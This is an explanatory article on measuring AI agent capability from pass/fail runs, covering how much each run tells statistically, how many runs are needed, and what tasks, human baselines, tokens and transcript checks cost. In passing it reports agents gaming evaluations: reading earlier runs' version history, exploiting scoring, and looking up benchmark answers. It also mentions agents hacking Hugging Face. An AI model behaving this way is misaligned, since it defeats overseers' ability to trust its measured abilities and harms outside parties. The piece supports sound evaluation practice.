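# Measuring AI capability from pass/fail runs: what each run tells, what it costs, and how to learn more from it

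## What a pass/fail run is and what it is meant to measure

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it run commands, edit files, search the web and read the results. The companies that build agents, and the government institutes and independent groups that check them, mostly measure what an agent can do by giving it a task, leaving it to work, and recording whether it passed or failed. A benchmark is a fixed collection of such tasks, and its headline result is usually the share of tasks the agent passed.

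A pass/fail run is a cheap way to test a model on a question it can answer quickly. But agents now work on tasks that take an hour or more, and each attempt still produces only a pass or a fail. Anyone with a fixed testing budget therefore needs to know how much they can learn from each run and each dollar, and how to learn more.

### One run from start to finish

Software repair is a good example because the work is realistic and a computer can check the result. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 2,294 tasks taken from GitHub, the site where many open-source programmers keep their code. Each task began as an "issue", a user's written report of a bug or a missing feature, which the program's own developers later resolved. The agent receives the issue, which averages about 195 words, and the code as it stood before the fix, which averages about 3,000 files and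 438,000 lines. It has to change the code to fix the bug or add the feature. The developers' own fixes changed about 33 lines on average, so much of the work is finding where to make the change.

A typical issue might be that a calendar library crashes whenever someone adds a year to 29 February. The run begins when the evaluator's software starts the environment, which is a container, a sealed-off copy of a computer system that holds the library and everything it depends on. Every run should get a fresh environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes internal tests in which the company's model, Claude, gained an unfair advantage by looking through the version history left by earlier runs.

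Inside the container, the agent works in a loop. The model writes a command, the surrounding software (the scaffold) runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. Each turn of the loop is a step. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes the scaffold as the prompts, tools and control logic that let a language model do such tasks. On the calendar task, the agent might search for the function that adds years, write a short script that reproduces the crash, change the function, and run the script again. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, in a very simple scaffold on 150 tasks of this type, and the average run took 61 steps.

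The scaffold can affect the result as much as the model does. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the model Devstral-2 in two scaffolds on the same 500 software tasks. It solved 63.5% in one and 34.9% in the other. A pass or fail is therefore a result for the whole agent, model and scaffold together, and "the model scored 35%" leaves out the scaffold.

The evaluator sets a budget for each run, which limits its steps, time, money or tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). Shen and colleagues allowed 100 steps, and 8% of their runs reached that limit. Budgets cut off far more runs on long tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 minutes for each of 46 demanding tasks, and of the 660 unsolved runs it sorted by cause, 518 ended because time ran out while the agent was still working. Such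 a fail means only that the agent did not finish within the budget.

When the agent stops, a script applies its changes to the code and runs a set of tests. Some of these tests check whether the agent has fixed the issue. They failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it. For the calendar library, one such test would add a year to 29 February and check that the result is a sensible date. The remaining tests passed both before and after the developers' fix. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) explains that tests like these show that a change does not break unrelated functions. In the original SWE-bench, each task has at least one test of the fix and a median of 51 more that check whether existing functions still work. The evaluator records a pass if the changes apply cleanly and every test passes, and a fail otherwise.

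Some evaluators add human review. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the research group METR launches six runs per task, searches the results for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring, and has several people examine the suspicious ones before it settles the scores.

### Outcome, success rate and ability

A pass/fail run shows only whether a particular agent passed a particular task on one occasion. Evaluators want to learn something more general, and it is easy to generalize from the result without noticing.

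If the evaluator runs the same agent on the same task again, the outcome may change. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, and a different word early on can lead to a different plan. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs, ten for each task in each of twelve set-ups, and found that repeated runs often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. Setting the randomness to zero did not prevent this, because the systems that run the model introduce small irregularities of their own. With five attempts at each task, one of their agents passed about 53% of the tasks at least once and about 16% all five times, so it both passed and failed on about 37% of the tasks.

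The outcome of a run depends on the agent's success rate on that task, which is the probability that it passes in one run. An evaluator can't observe this rate directly but can estimate it by repeating the run. Success rates vary widely between tasks. Shen and colleagues ran an agent eight times on each of 150 tasks. It passed 77 tasks every time, failed 28 every time, and had mixed results on the other 45. Its overall pass rate was 68%, but very few individual tasks had a success rate close to that.

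Ability is how well an agent would do on a kind of work, including work that is in no benchmark. A company that wants to know whether an agent can maintain its software is interested in this ability, not in the calendar library itself. Ability can't be observed directly, so the evaluator has to estimate it by combining many outcomes and making assumptions about how the tasks relate to each other and to work outside the benchmark.

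Those assumptions matter because different patterns of success can give the same average. One agent might always pass half of the tasks and never pass the other half, while another might have an even chance on every task. Both score 50%, but working with them would be very different. METR reports a case between these two. On tasks that take a human expert from 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and varied on the rest.

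METR measures how hard a task is by paying skilled people to attempt it, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agent. Each measured attempt is called a human baseline. METR uses these baselines to express an agent's ability as a "time horizon", a length of task measured in human working time. The people it hires have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start without context on the task, like a new colleague or a freelancer, and METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need. Its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier work, so an ability estimated from these tasks can't be assumed to extend to such work without further evidence.

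### Why evaluators record pass or fail

The most obvious reason to score runs as pass or fail is that scoring can be automated. Once someone has written the tests, a computer can score the thousandth run as easily as the first. Anthropic lists speed, low cost, objectivity and reproducibility among the strengths of code-based checks. Kapoor and colleagues carried out 21,730 runs for about $40,000 in computing, and human graders could hardly have scored that many for a similar price.

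Pass and fail also mean the same thing, at least formally, across very different tasks. Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark, has 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, including compiling programs, training models and configuring systems. There is no natural unit for comparing a trained model with a configured server, but the tasks share a format. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as having a written instruction, a container, a test suite and a reference solution that demonstrates one valid approach. Each test suite gives a pass or a fail, so the evaluator can count passes across all the tasks.

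Pass/fail tests also make disputes easier to settle, because a developer whose model fails can rerun the tests and see the failure. Open-ended work is often graded instead by an LLM judge, a language model that may give the same work different marks on different days. *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark of varied agent tasks, uses fixed test scripts for this reason and accepts a task only if the reference solution passes them. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict.

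A pass/fail result can be repeatable and still be wrong. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of research papers. A researcher at the company then found, among other faults, that the grader had rejected the answer "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". With the grading fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%. METR found that some of its own tasks told the agent to reach a stated score when the grader required a higher one, so agents lost marks for following the instructions. Passes can also mislead. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that looked up the benchmark's answers online instead of working them out. Binary scoring removes arguments about how to read a result, but a pass or fail doesn't show whether the test required the right thing.

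### What the evaluator throws away

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. A pass/fail run can yield at most one bit, and it yields less whenever the evaluator could have guessed the result. If Shen and colleagues had paid for a ninth run on one of the 77 tasks that their agent had passed eight times, it would very probably have passed again, and they would have learned almost nothing.

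Suppose that two runs on the calendar task fail. In one, the agent misreads the issue at its first step, blames the code that prints dates, and spends the next sixty steps rewriting that code, which already worked. In the other, the agent finds the right function, reproduces the crash and fixes it, but then tidies a neighbouring line in its final edit and breaks a test about weekdays. The evaluator records both runs as fails, although the second agent had solved the reported problem and might have passed if it had checked its work once more. The first agent would have used any extra steps to continue the same mistake.

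Real failures spread over this whole range. Li and colleagues divided each of their tasks into parts, had a script check each part, and combined the results into a graded score, meaning one with more than two possible values, from 0 to 1. They ran 17 models on 46 tasks, 782 runs in all, and counted a run as a pass if it scored at least 0.95. Fifty runs passed, 241 made almost no progress and scored below 0.05, and the other 491 fell in between. A plain count of passes treats those 491 runs the same as the 241. Two of the models, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20, passed no tasks and so look identical on that count, but their average scores were 0.25 and 0.10, and Kimi K2.6 reached 0.94 on one task.

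It is less clear how much such a near miss means, because the score depends on how the designers divided the task and weighted its parts. On one task, seven different models stopped on their own with scores between 0.80 and 0.87, each with about twenty minutes left. When so many models stop at similar scores, the missing part may well be the hard part, and a score of 0.85 would then make them look closer to success than they were.

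Software runs without graded parts show a similar mixture. *AgentLens* (2026) compares the course of each run with solution processes known to work. Of the failed runs, 54.9% stayed fairly close to such a process and 45.1% went off track, though this split depends on a threshold that the method's designers chose. The passing runs were also mixed, and included "lucky passes" that succeeded despite a poor process.

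Evaluators normally keep a transcript of what the agent wrote, did and received in return, which preserves most of what the pass/fail result leaves out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 transcripts from agents built on nine models that attempted 71 cybersecurity puzzles. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30%. A table of pass rates counts every unsolved attempt as a fail, whether the agent lacked the skill, refused the task or triggered the filter.

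## How much one pass or fail can tell

A pass/fail run yields at most one bit. How far it falls short depends on p, the agent's success rate on the task.

### Why one bit is only a ceiling

Information theory measures how much someone learns from an event by how improbable the event was. An event with probability q carries −log₂ q bits, so one with probability 1/4 carries two. A run can only pass or fail, so the average information in its outcome, its entropy, is

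H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

One run gives an average of 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 bits at p = 0.1 and 0.08 bits at p = 0.01. The last figure is low because a pass, which gives 6.6 bits, happens only about once in a hundred runs, and each of the other 99 gives about 0.014 bits. The formula is symmetrical, so a task the agent nearly always passes is as uninformative as one it nearly always fails.

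Even these figures overstate what an evaluator learns about the agent, because entropy includes uncertainty due to luck. Suppose the evaluator knows nothing about the success rate p and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). A pass and a fail are then equally likely, so the outcome has a full bit of entropy. If the evaluator knew p before the run, the outcome would still be uncertain, since an agent with a 70% success rate fails three times in ten. This uncertainty due to chance, H(p), averages 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits, over all values of p. Only the remaining 0.28 bits are about the success rate. Statisticians call this the mutual information between the outcome and p.

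One pass moves the evaluator's best estimate of the task's success rate p from 1/2 to 2/3 and shrinks the standard deviation of the evaluator's belief about p from 0.29 to 0.24. A second run adds about 0.20 bits of information about p, and eight runs together give about 1.1 bits.

The figure of 0.28 bits depends on the uniform prior. If the evaluator knew that the agent either always passes a task or always fails it, and considered the two equally likely, a single run would reveal p and so give one full bit about it. Real benchmarks seem to fall between these two cases. *AgentLens* reports repeat tests in which a mid-range model attempted 32 test cases five times each. It passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time and varied on the other 16. Shen and colleagues ran 150 tasks eight times each, and 105 of them had the same result in every run. On benchmarks like these, the first run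 of a task often gives more than 0.28 bits about that task, and later runs often give less.

### From a task to an ability

To get from success rates to ability, evaluators need some account of how ability and difficulty produce passes and fails. The usual one comes from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare students who sat different questions. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply it to language models in this form:

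P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the agent's ability, b is the task's difficulty on the same scale, and a is a slope that sets how quickly the chance of passing rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With a slope of 1, an agent one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time, and one 4.6 units above it passes 99% of the time. The units have no meaning until they are tied to something familiar. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) ties them to time by defining a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the time a person needs for it.

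With this model an evaluator can work out how precisely a run pins down ability. Write x = 1 for a pass and x = 0 for a fail. The logarithm of the probability of the outcome is

x ln p + (1 − x) ln(1 − p)

The next step is to see how this changes as θ changes. In the logistic model, p rises with θ at the rate a·p(1 − p). Differentiating the line above with respect to θ and substituting that rate leaves only

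a(x − p)

This quantity measures how hard the outcome pushes the ability estimate up or down. It averages zero over many runs, and its variance is the Fisher information of the run. Since the variance of a pass/fail outcome is p(1 − p), the result is

I(θ) = a² p(1 − p)

Fisher information adds up over independent runs, and the standard error of a good ability estimate is about one divided by the square root of the total information. A run contributes 0.25a² at p = 0.5 and 0.0099a², about 1/25 as much, at p = 0.01.

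| Success rate p | Entropy of the outcome (bits) | Information about ability, relative to p = 0.5 | Runs needed to match 100 runs at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 119 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 278 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 526 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 2,525 |

An evaluator learns only slightly less from a run when the agent has a 30% chance of passing than when it has a 50% chance, so tasks don't have to match an agent's ability exactly. The evaluator learns much less when the chance is below about 10% or, by symmetry, above 90%. Such tasks are common. The eight benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) contain 5,255 items, and many reveal little about any given model because nearly all models pass them or nearly all fail them. The testing method in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) skips such items for the same reason.

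The table may seem odd, because the standard error of an estimated success rate is smaller when the true rate is near zero. After 100 runs, it is 5 percentage points if the true rate is 50% and only 1 point if it is 1%. But an error of 1 point is as large as the 1% rate itself. The agent might pass once in 50 attempts or once in 1,000, and those two rates imply very different abilities.

The information from a run also depends on the square of the task's slope, so a run on a task with twice the slope gives as much information as four runs on the other task at the same success rate. Hofmann and colleagues found that many of the questions with shallow slopes had wrong answer keys, which makes sense, since a better model gains nothing on a question whose official answer is wrong. They estimated slopes and difficulties from the results of 102 language models on ordinary question benchmarks. That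 many results would be hard to collect when each one takes an agent several hours.

The logistic model also assumes that a weak enough agent never passes, but real agents sometimes pass by exploiting the scoring. Suppose 1% of runs pass this way regardless of the agent's ability. If the agent solves a task legitimately 50% of the time, the evaluator loses about 2% of the information about its ability. If it solves the task legitimately only 1% of the time, about half of all passes are false, and the evaluator loses about half of an already small amount of information. Evaluators therefore have to check passes much more carefully on very hard tasks.

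### How many runs an answer takes

The standard error of a success rate estimated from n independent runs is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true success rate. At p = 0.5, 100 runs give a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. Halving the error requires four times as many runs, and reducing it to 1 point requires 2,500 runs.

Comparing two agents is harder, because both estimates are uncertain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions an evaluator needs. For two agents with true success rates of 50% and 60%, tested on separate independent runs, it reduces to

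n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.10² ≈ 385 runs for each agent

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the agents are equally good. The 0.84 gives the evaluator an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The 0.25 and 0.24 are p(1 − p) for the two agents, and the 0.10 is the gap between them. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, small improvements take many runs to confirm. Telling 50% from 53% takes about 4,350 runs for each agent.

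Developers often announce improvements of about that size after running each task once. When Bjarnason and colleagues scored each of their ten passes through the 500 software tasks separately, an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They warn that a reported gain of two or three points may be noise.

When an agent has failed every run of a task, the formula for the standard error gives zero, which would imply that the evaluator is certain the agent can't do it. A better approach is to find the highest success rate, p, that is still plausible after those failures. The chance of n fails in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 fails in a row, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3%. With few runs, this approximation is too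 rough and the exact solution is better. After eight fails in a row, the exact upper limit is 31%, so the agent may still pass the task now and then. The same reasoning gives an upper limit on how often an agent might fail a task that it has always passed.

### Why repeats have a limit

All of these figures depend on the runs being independent. An evaluator could make 400 runs by trying 400 tasks once each or 20 tasks 20 times each, but the second set would give much less information about ability.

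Suppose that an evaluator picks n tasks at random from a large population of similar tasks, runs each one K times and averages the results. Two things could have come out differently. The evaluator might have picked other tasks, and the agent might have been luckier or unluckier on the tasks it got. The variance of the average has a part for each:

variance of the mean = between-task variance / n + within-task variance / (nK)

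The between-task variance measures how much success rates differ from task to task. The within-task variance is the average of p(1 − p), where p is a task's success rate, and measures how much results vary by chance between runs of the same task. Increasing K, the number of runs per task, averages out this chance variation but doesn't reduce the between-task term, because running a task again doesn't change which tasks the evaluator picked.

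*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) describes two models that always give the same answers to the same questions. Model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52, and repeating the test would not change either score. But a different set of 100 questions would typically change each score by about five, so B's two-question lead is poor evidence that B is better.

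For pass/fail results, the between-task and within-task variances add up to m(1 − m), where m is the mean success rate, because a single run on a randomly chosen task passes with probability m. If an agent always passes half of its tasks and never passes the rest, the between-task variance is 0.25 and the within-task variance is zero, so repeating a task adds no information. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each task has a within-task variance of 0.25 and no between-task variance, so a repeat is as useful as a new task.

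Miller works through a case between these two, in which success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The between-task variance is then 1/12 and the within-task variance is 1/6. With 100 tasks, this gives the standard errors below, in percentage points.

| Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error with 100 tasks | Standard error if every run used a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
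| 2 | 200 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 400 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 600 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 2.9 | 0 |

Running 400 tasks once each measures capability better than running 100 tasks any number of times. Repeating tasks can still make sense, because a new task can cost far more than another run of an old one.

The share of variance that comes from differences between tasks, rather than from chance variation between runs, depends on both the agent and the tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured this share on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for reasoning, calculation and web search, by running two search-equipped models 64 times on each question. On the hardest level, the model based on GPT-4o passed 6.6% of the time, and differences between questions accounted for only 30% of the variance. The model based on GPT-5 passed 44.2%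 of the time, and the share was 63%. On the easier levels, the share ranged from 56% to 77%. When the share is 77%, running each task an unlimited number of times instead of once would cut the standard error by only about 12%. When it is 30%, the cut would be about 45%. The figures for the hardest level come from just 26 questions, and a run that exceeded two minutes counted as a fail, so they are only a rough guide to longer agent tasks.

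The results of Bjarnason and colleagues show how the split can mislead an evaluator. One of their agents averaged 31.4% over ten passes through the same 500 tasks, and the ten scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 point. Because the tasks didn't change, that standard deviation reflects only luck. If the 500 tasks are a sample from a wider population, the formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for a single pass, so an evaluator who took the standard deviation as the margin of error would understate it by about half.

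The opposite mistake is to treat every run as a separate task. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated an agent that attempts 20 tasks 20 times each, with success rates drawn evenly from 0 to 1. The average success rate was 48.25%. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while the correct calculation gave 7.3, nearly three times as much. As they increased the repeats per task to 100, the incorrect figure kept shrinking, but the correct one levelled off because there were still only 20 tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues give the correct split in their paper, but they also recommend a confidence interval that divides by the total number of runs, the calculation Milletarì and Kundu warn against.

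Milletarì and Kundu's framework has three levels: scenarios such as retail or banking, tasks within a scenario, and runs of a task. The variance at each level carries up to the next in the same way. The framework splits the variance using the law of total variance, which is much older than AI. Miller had already applied it to language-model evaluations in 2024, and Milletarì and Kundu cite him for the formula. Their main addition is to carry the uncertainty through all three levels, and through other measures such as the chance that an agent passes a task at least once in several tries.

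How much a pass or fail can tell also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company with 20 fixed procedures to automate may care only about those 20. If so, it has no between-task uncertainty, and with enough repeats it can measure the average success rate as precisely as it likes. An evaluator who wants to measure ability has to assume that the tasks are roughly a random sample of the work in question, but benchmark designers rarely choose tasks that way. More runs can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks, and the standard error doesn't reflect the resulting bias.

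Related tasks also provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated tasks. METR's suite has about 230 tasks from about 80 families, and an agent that can do one task in a family can probably do others. Miller measured this effect on a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was three times as large once he allowed for questions that shared a passage.

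Miller advises against setting a model's randomness to zero to remove luck from its results. In his example, the model's success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. With randomness at zero, it always passes the tasks where its rate was above 50% and always fails the rest. This removes the within-task variance but triples the between-task variance from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs can no longer reduce any of the variance. The setting can also change the success rate being measured. When Bjarnason and colleagues set one model's randomness to zero, its average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

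### Comparing agents on the same tasks

Repeats are more useful when the evaluator only wants to know which of two agents is better. If both attempt the same tasks, a hard selection of tasks lowers both scores, and much of that effect cancels in the difference between them. Miller shows that giving both agents the same n tasks reduces the variance of the difference by 2/n times the covariance of their success rates, which measures how far the same tasks are easy or hard for both. This reduction requires no extra runs.

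His example of the saving contains an error. He assumes that both models have expected scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between them, and gives the variance of the difference as 1/9, but his formula gives 1/12. The same error affects his advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, which is based on a calculation that 969 are needed to detect a gap of 3 percentage points. The correct variance gives 727. Both figures also leave out the random variation in individual runs, which would raise the number needed.

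Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found a rule of thumb that holds for many benchmarks. When two models attempt the same questions once each, the variance of the difference between their scores is about the same as the variance of one model's score, or half what it would be if they attempted separate questions. By that rule, about 200 shared tasks would be enough to tell a 50% pass rate from a 60% one, instead of 385 separate tasks for each model.

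Most of the noise left after pairing is usually luck, which repeats can reduce. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, Wang calculates that two models scoring about 50% would need to be 11 points apart for the difference to be significant if the evaluator ignored the pairing and ran each question once. With pairing and averaged repeats, 2 to 4 points would be enough. He also compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) on 500 software tasks. With one attempt per task, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. When he averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints, it rose to 3.5. These two versions were unusually alike, so task difficulty cancelled almost completely. Agents from different companies will differ more in which tasks are hard for them, so repeats will help less in comparing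 them.

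## What the runs cost

One run may cost an evaluator a few cents and another thousands of dollars, although the calculations so far treat all runs as costing the same. The evaluator has usually also spent a good deal before the first run on designing the task, debugging it and timing people on it. These costs are paid once per task, so they are spread across all the agents tested on it. Each run then adds the cost of model usage, machine time and checking.

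### Building a task and timing people on it

David Rein, a researcher at METR, said in an AXRP podcast interview recorded in September 2025, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that creating the tasks was the most expensive and difficult part of METR's time-horizon work. METR either writes a task from scratch or adapts existing work to its test software. Adapting real work makes it easier to believe that the task resembles what people do in their jobs, but someone still has to build the environment, write the scoring script and debug both.

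Rein put no dollar figure on this. Kapoor and colleagues describe the labour in a much smaller job, getting an existing benchmark to run with new agents. Connecting one benchmark could take a person-week before they wrote shared software to do it, and now takes hours. In a study covered in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR priced skilled human work at $150 an hour. At that rate a 40-hour week costs $6,000, and connecting nine benchmarks at a week each would cost $54,000, more than Kapoor and colleagues spent on all their runs.

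METR also has to pay the people who attempt the tasks. Rein recalled that the baselines for HCAST, METR's main set of software tasks, cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly low hundreds of thousands. That excludes RE-Bench, a separate set of machine-learning research problems that take an engineer roughly eight hours each. METR staff have estimated the work of obtaining baselines for the two sets at several researcher-years, and the baselines are still incomplete. One researcher-year of 2,000 hours would cost $300,000 at $150 an hour, so organising the baselines may well have cost more than paying the people who attempted the tasks.

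The cost of a human baseline rises faster than the length of the task, partly because fewer people are qualified to attempt longer tasks. Plenty of programmers can write a short script to process a data file, which is one of METR's intermediate tasks. One of its hardest tasks uses a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short fingerprint. The goal is to find two inputs with the same fingerprint, which requires knowing the published attacks on MD5, picking a suitable one and adapting it. Rein thought that METR had no human baseline for this task and had estimated the time instead.

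People also fail long tasks more often, since they have more chances to take a wrong turn, run into something they don't know, or give up. METR sets a task's length to the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, which limits the effect of one very slow person. A failed attempt therefore costs money but adds nothing to the estimate. Rein acknowledged that failures carry information about difficulty, but thought METR would need more people per task to use it.

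To illustrate the effect, suppose a baseliner earns $150 an hour, has a 2% chance each hour of making a mistake they can't recover from, and is paid for the full length of the task whether or not they succeed. These numbers are invented. The cost of one successful baseline is then the pay for one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds.

| Length of task | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Cost per successful baseline |
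|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% | $150 |
| 8 hours | 85% | $1,400 |
| 40 hours | 45% | $13,500 |
| 160 hours | 4% | $610,000 |

The 40-hour task is 40 times as long as the one-hour task but costs about 88 times as much to baseline. The figure in the last row is certainly too high, because a sensible evaluator would stop hopeless attempts early. Still, it suggests why nobody is likely to time many people on month-long tasks. Rein expected baselines for tasks lasting weeks or months to get expensive, and thought they could at some point become the dominant cost.

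Critics have asked why METR doesn't simply buy more long tasks. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, though for a wide range of projects. Its staff have replied that they are working on longer tasks, and that money isn't the only difficulty. Most work that takes a person more than about 16 hours depends on colleagues, on knowledge of earlier decisions, and on goals that change along the way. If a task designer removes all of this, a script can score the task, but the task is less like the job.

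A long task may also be out of date by the time it is ready. METR and the research group Epoch AI collaborated on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs. According to METR staff, it was less like the rest of METR's suite than they wanted, and models seem to have partly saturated it during development. More money would not have prevented that. A baseline on a month-long task also takes at least a month of calendar time, during which AI companies may release another generation of models.

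### Running the agent and checking the result

Developers charge for a model by the token, and they charge more for the text it writes than for the text it reads. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Kapoor and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, covers nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Its 21,730 runs cost $40,000 in total. The average run cost $1.84 and used about 115,000 tokens.

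Few runs will have cost close to that average, because prices differ so much between models. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40. At those prices, a hypothetical run in which the model reads 100,000 tokens and writes 15,000 would cost $2.63 with Claude and 1.6 cents with Gemini, a ratio of about 164. Prices can differ even when scores don't. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but GPT-5 cost about five times as much. Someone choosing a model to work with can use that comparison to save money, but an evaluator who needs to know what GPT-5 can do still has to pay for runs with GPT-5.

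Long research tasks cost far more. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, in a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, and The Decoder reports that the spending limit was $10,000 per run. That is over 5,000 times the average cost of a run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The limit covered computing for experiments as well as the use of the model, because an agent has to train a model to test whether its idea makes training faster. The tasks were not pass/fail, but adding a pass mark would not change the cost.

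A published cost per task may cover many attempts, and it can be badly wrong. In December 2024 OpenAI showed results for its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. The foundation that maintains the benchmark first estimated that the most expensive version of o3 had cost about $3,000 per puzzle. It later raised this to perhaps $30,000, according to Liberal.gr's *Πιο δαπανηρό στη λειτουργία του από ό,τι είχε εκτιμηθεί το μοντέλο o3*, a Greek summary of a TechCrunch report. OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3, so the foundation used the price of a similar model. This version of o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, so even the higher estimate is about $29 per attempt.

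Some evaluators don't pay for tokens. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that attackers stole a METR access key in March 2026 and used $600,000 of credits over three weeks before anyone noticed. A model developer had given METR the credits. METR explained that it was used to running evaluations that consume many tokens, which suggests that its normal usage is high. The incident is weak evidence of how high, because METR received no bill and its usage dashboard hid part of the problem.

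An organisation's total token usage would be a poor estimate of a benchmark's cost, because its staff also do other work. For example, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) investigates an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Any tokens spent on such work should not be counted in the cost of a benchmark run.

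Machines are a smaller expense on most software tasks, where an ordinary rented computer can host the environment. They cost more when a task needs graphics processors to train models. Kapoor and colleagues ran their agents on hundreds of rented machines at once, which cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours. This shouldn't change the machine bill much, because renting a hundred machines for one hour costs about the same as renting one for a hundred hours. The shorter wait matters to an evaluator who has only a few days with a model before its release.

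Staff time for checking transcripts is easy to leave out of a budget, but it can cost more than everything else. If a researcher spent ten minutes on each of the 21,730 transcripts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the work would take about 3,600 hours. At $150 an hour, it would cost about $543,000, almost 14 times as much as the runs. Kapoor and colleagues instead used a language model to help search the logs from four of the nine benchmarks.

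Skipping the checks can also waste money or produce misleading results. In the logs for TAU-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found that one scaffold had leaked data to the agents. They had to drop that scaffold's results after paying what they describe as a significant amount for the runs. In METR's speedrun test, two of the six models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, appeared to speed up training until careful verification showed that the gains were random noise.

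### The price of a unit of information

An evaluator can compare runs of different prices by dividing the cost of a run, C, by the Fisher information it gives about ability:

cost per unit of information = C / (a² p(1 − p))

One unit of information gives an ability estimate with a standard error of 1 on the model's scale, and four units reduce the standard error to 0.5. If the task's slope a is 1 and the true success rate p is 50%, a standard error of 0.5 gives a 95% interval for the success rate of about 27% to 73%, which is still a rough estimate.

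The next table compares two invented tasks, both with a slope of 1. The prices and success rates are only for illustration.

| | Short task | Long task |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one run | $5 | $500 |
| Success rate p | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Information per run | 0.25 | 0.0475 |
| Cost per unit of information | $20 | $10,526 |
| Runs needed for a standard error of 0.5 | 16 | 85 |
| Cost of those runs | $80 | $42,500 |

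Information from the long task costs about 526 times as much as information from the short one. Each run is 100 times as expensive, and the lower success rate adds a factor of 5.3. A steeper slope could in principle make up the difference, but information grows with the square of the slope, so the long task's slope would have to be about 23 times the short one's. The evaluator would also need to spread the 85 runs over many different long tasks, for the reasons given in the last section, and someone would have to build those tasks.

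Judged only by cost per unit of information, the long task is never worth running. Even if a later agent passed it half the time, the logistic model implies that the agent would pass the short task 95% of the time. A unit of information would then cost $105 from the short task and $2,000 from the long one.

The formula is flawed because it assumes that both tasks measure the same ability. An agent might be very good at ten-minute jobs and still be unable to notice and repair its own mistakes over two days. Short tasks would then give a cheap, precise estimate of the wrong ability. A fair comparison would use only tasks that depend on the ability in question, which may rule out most of the cheap ones when the claim is about long work. Evaluators have to pay for at least some long runs to find out how well short tasks can stand in for them.

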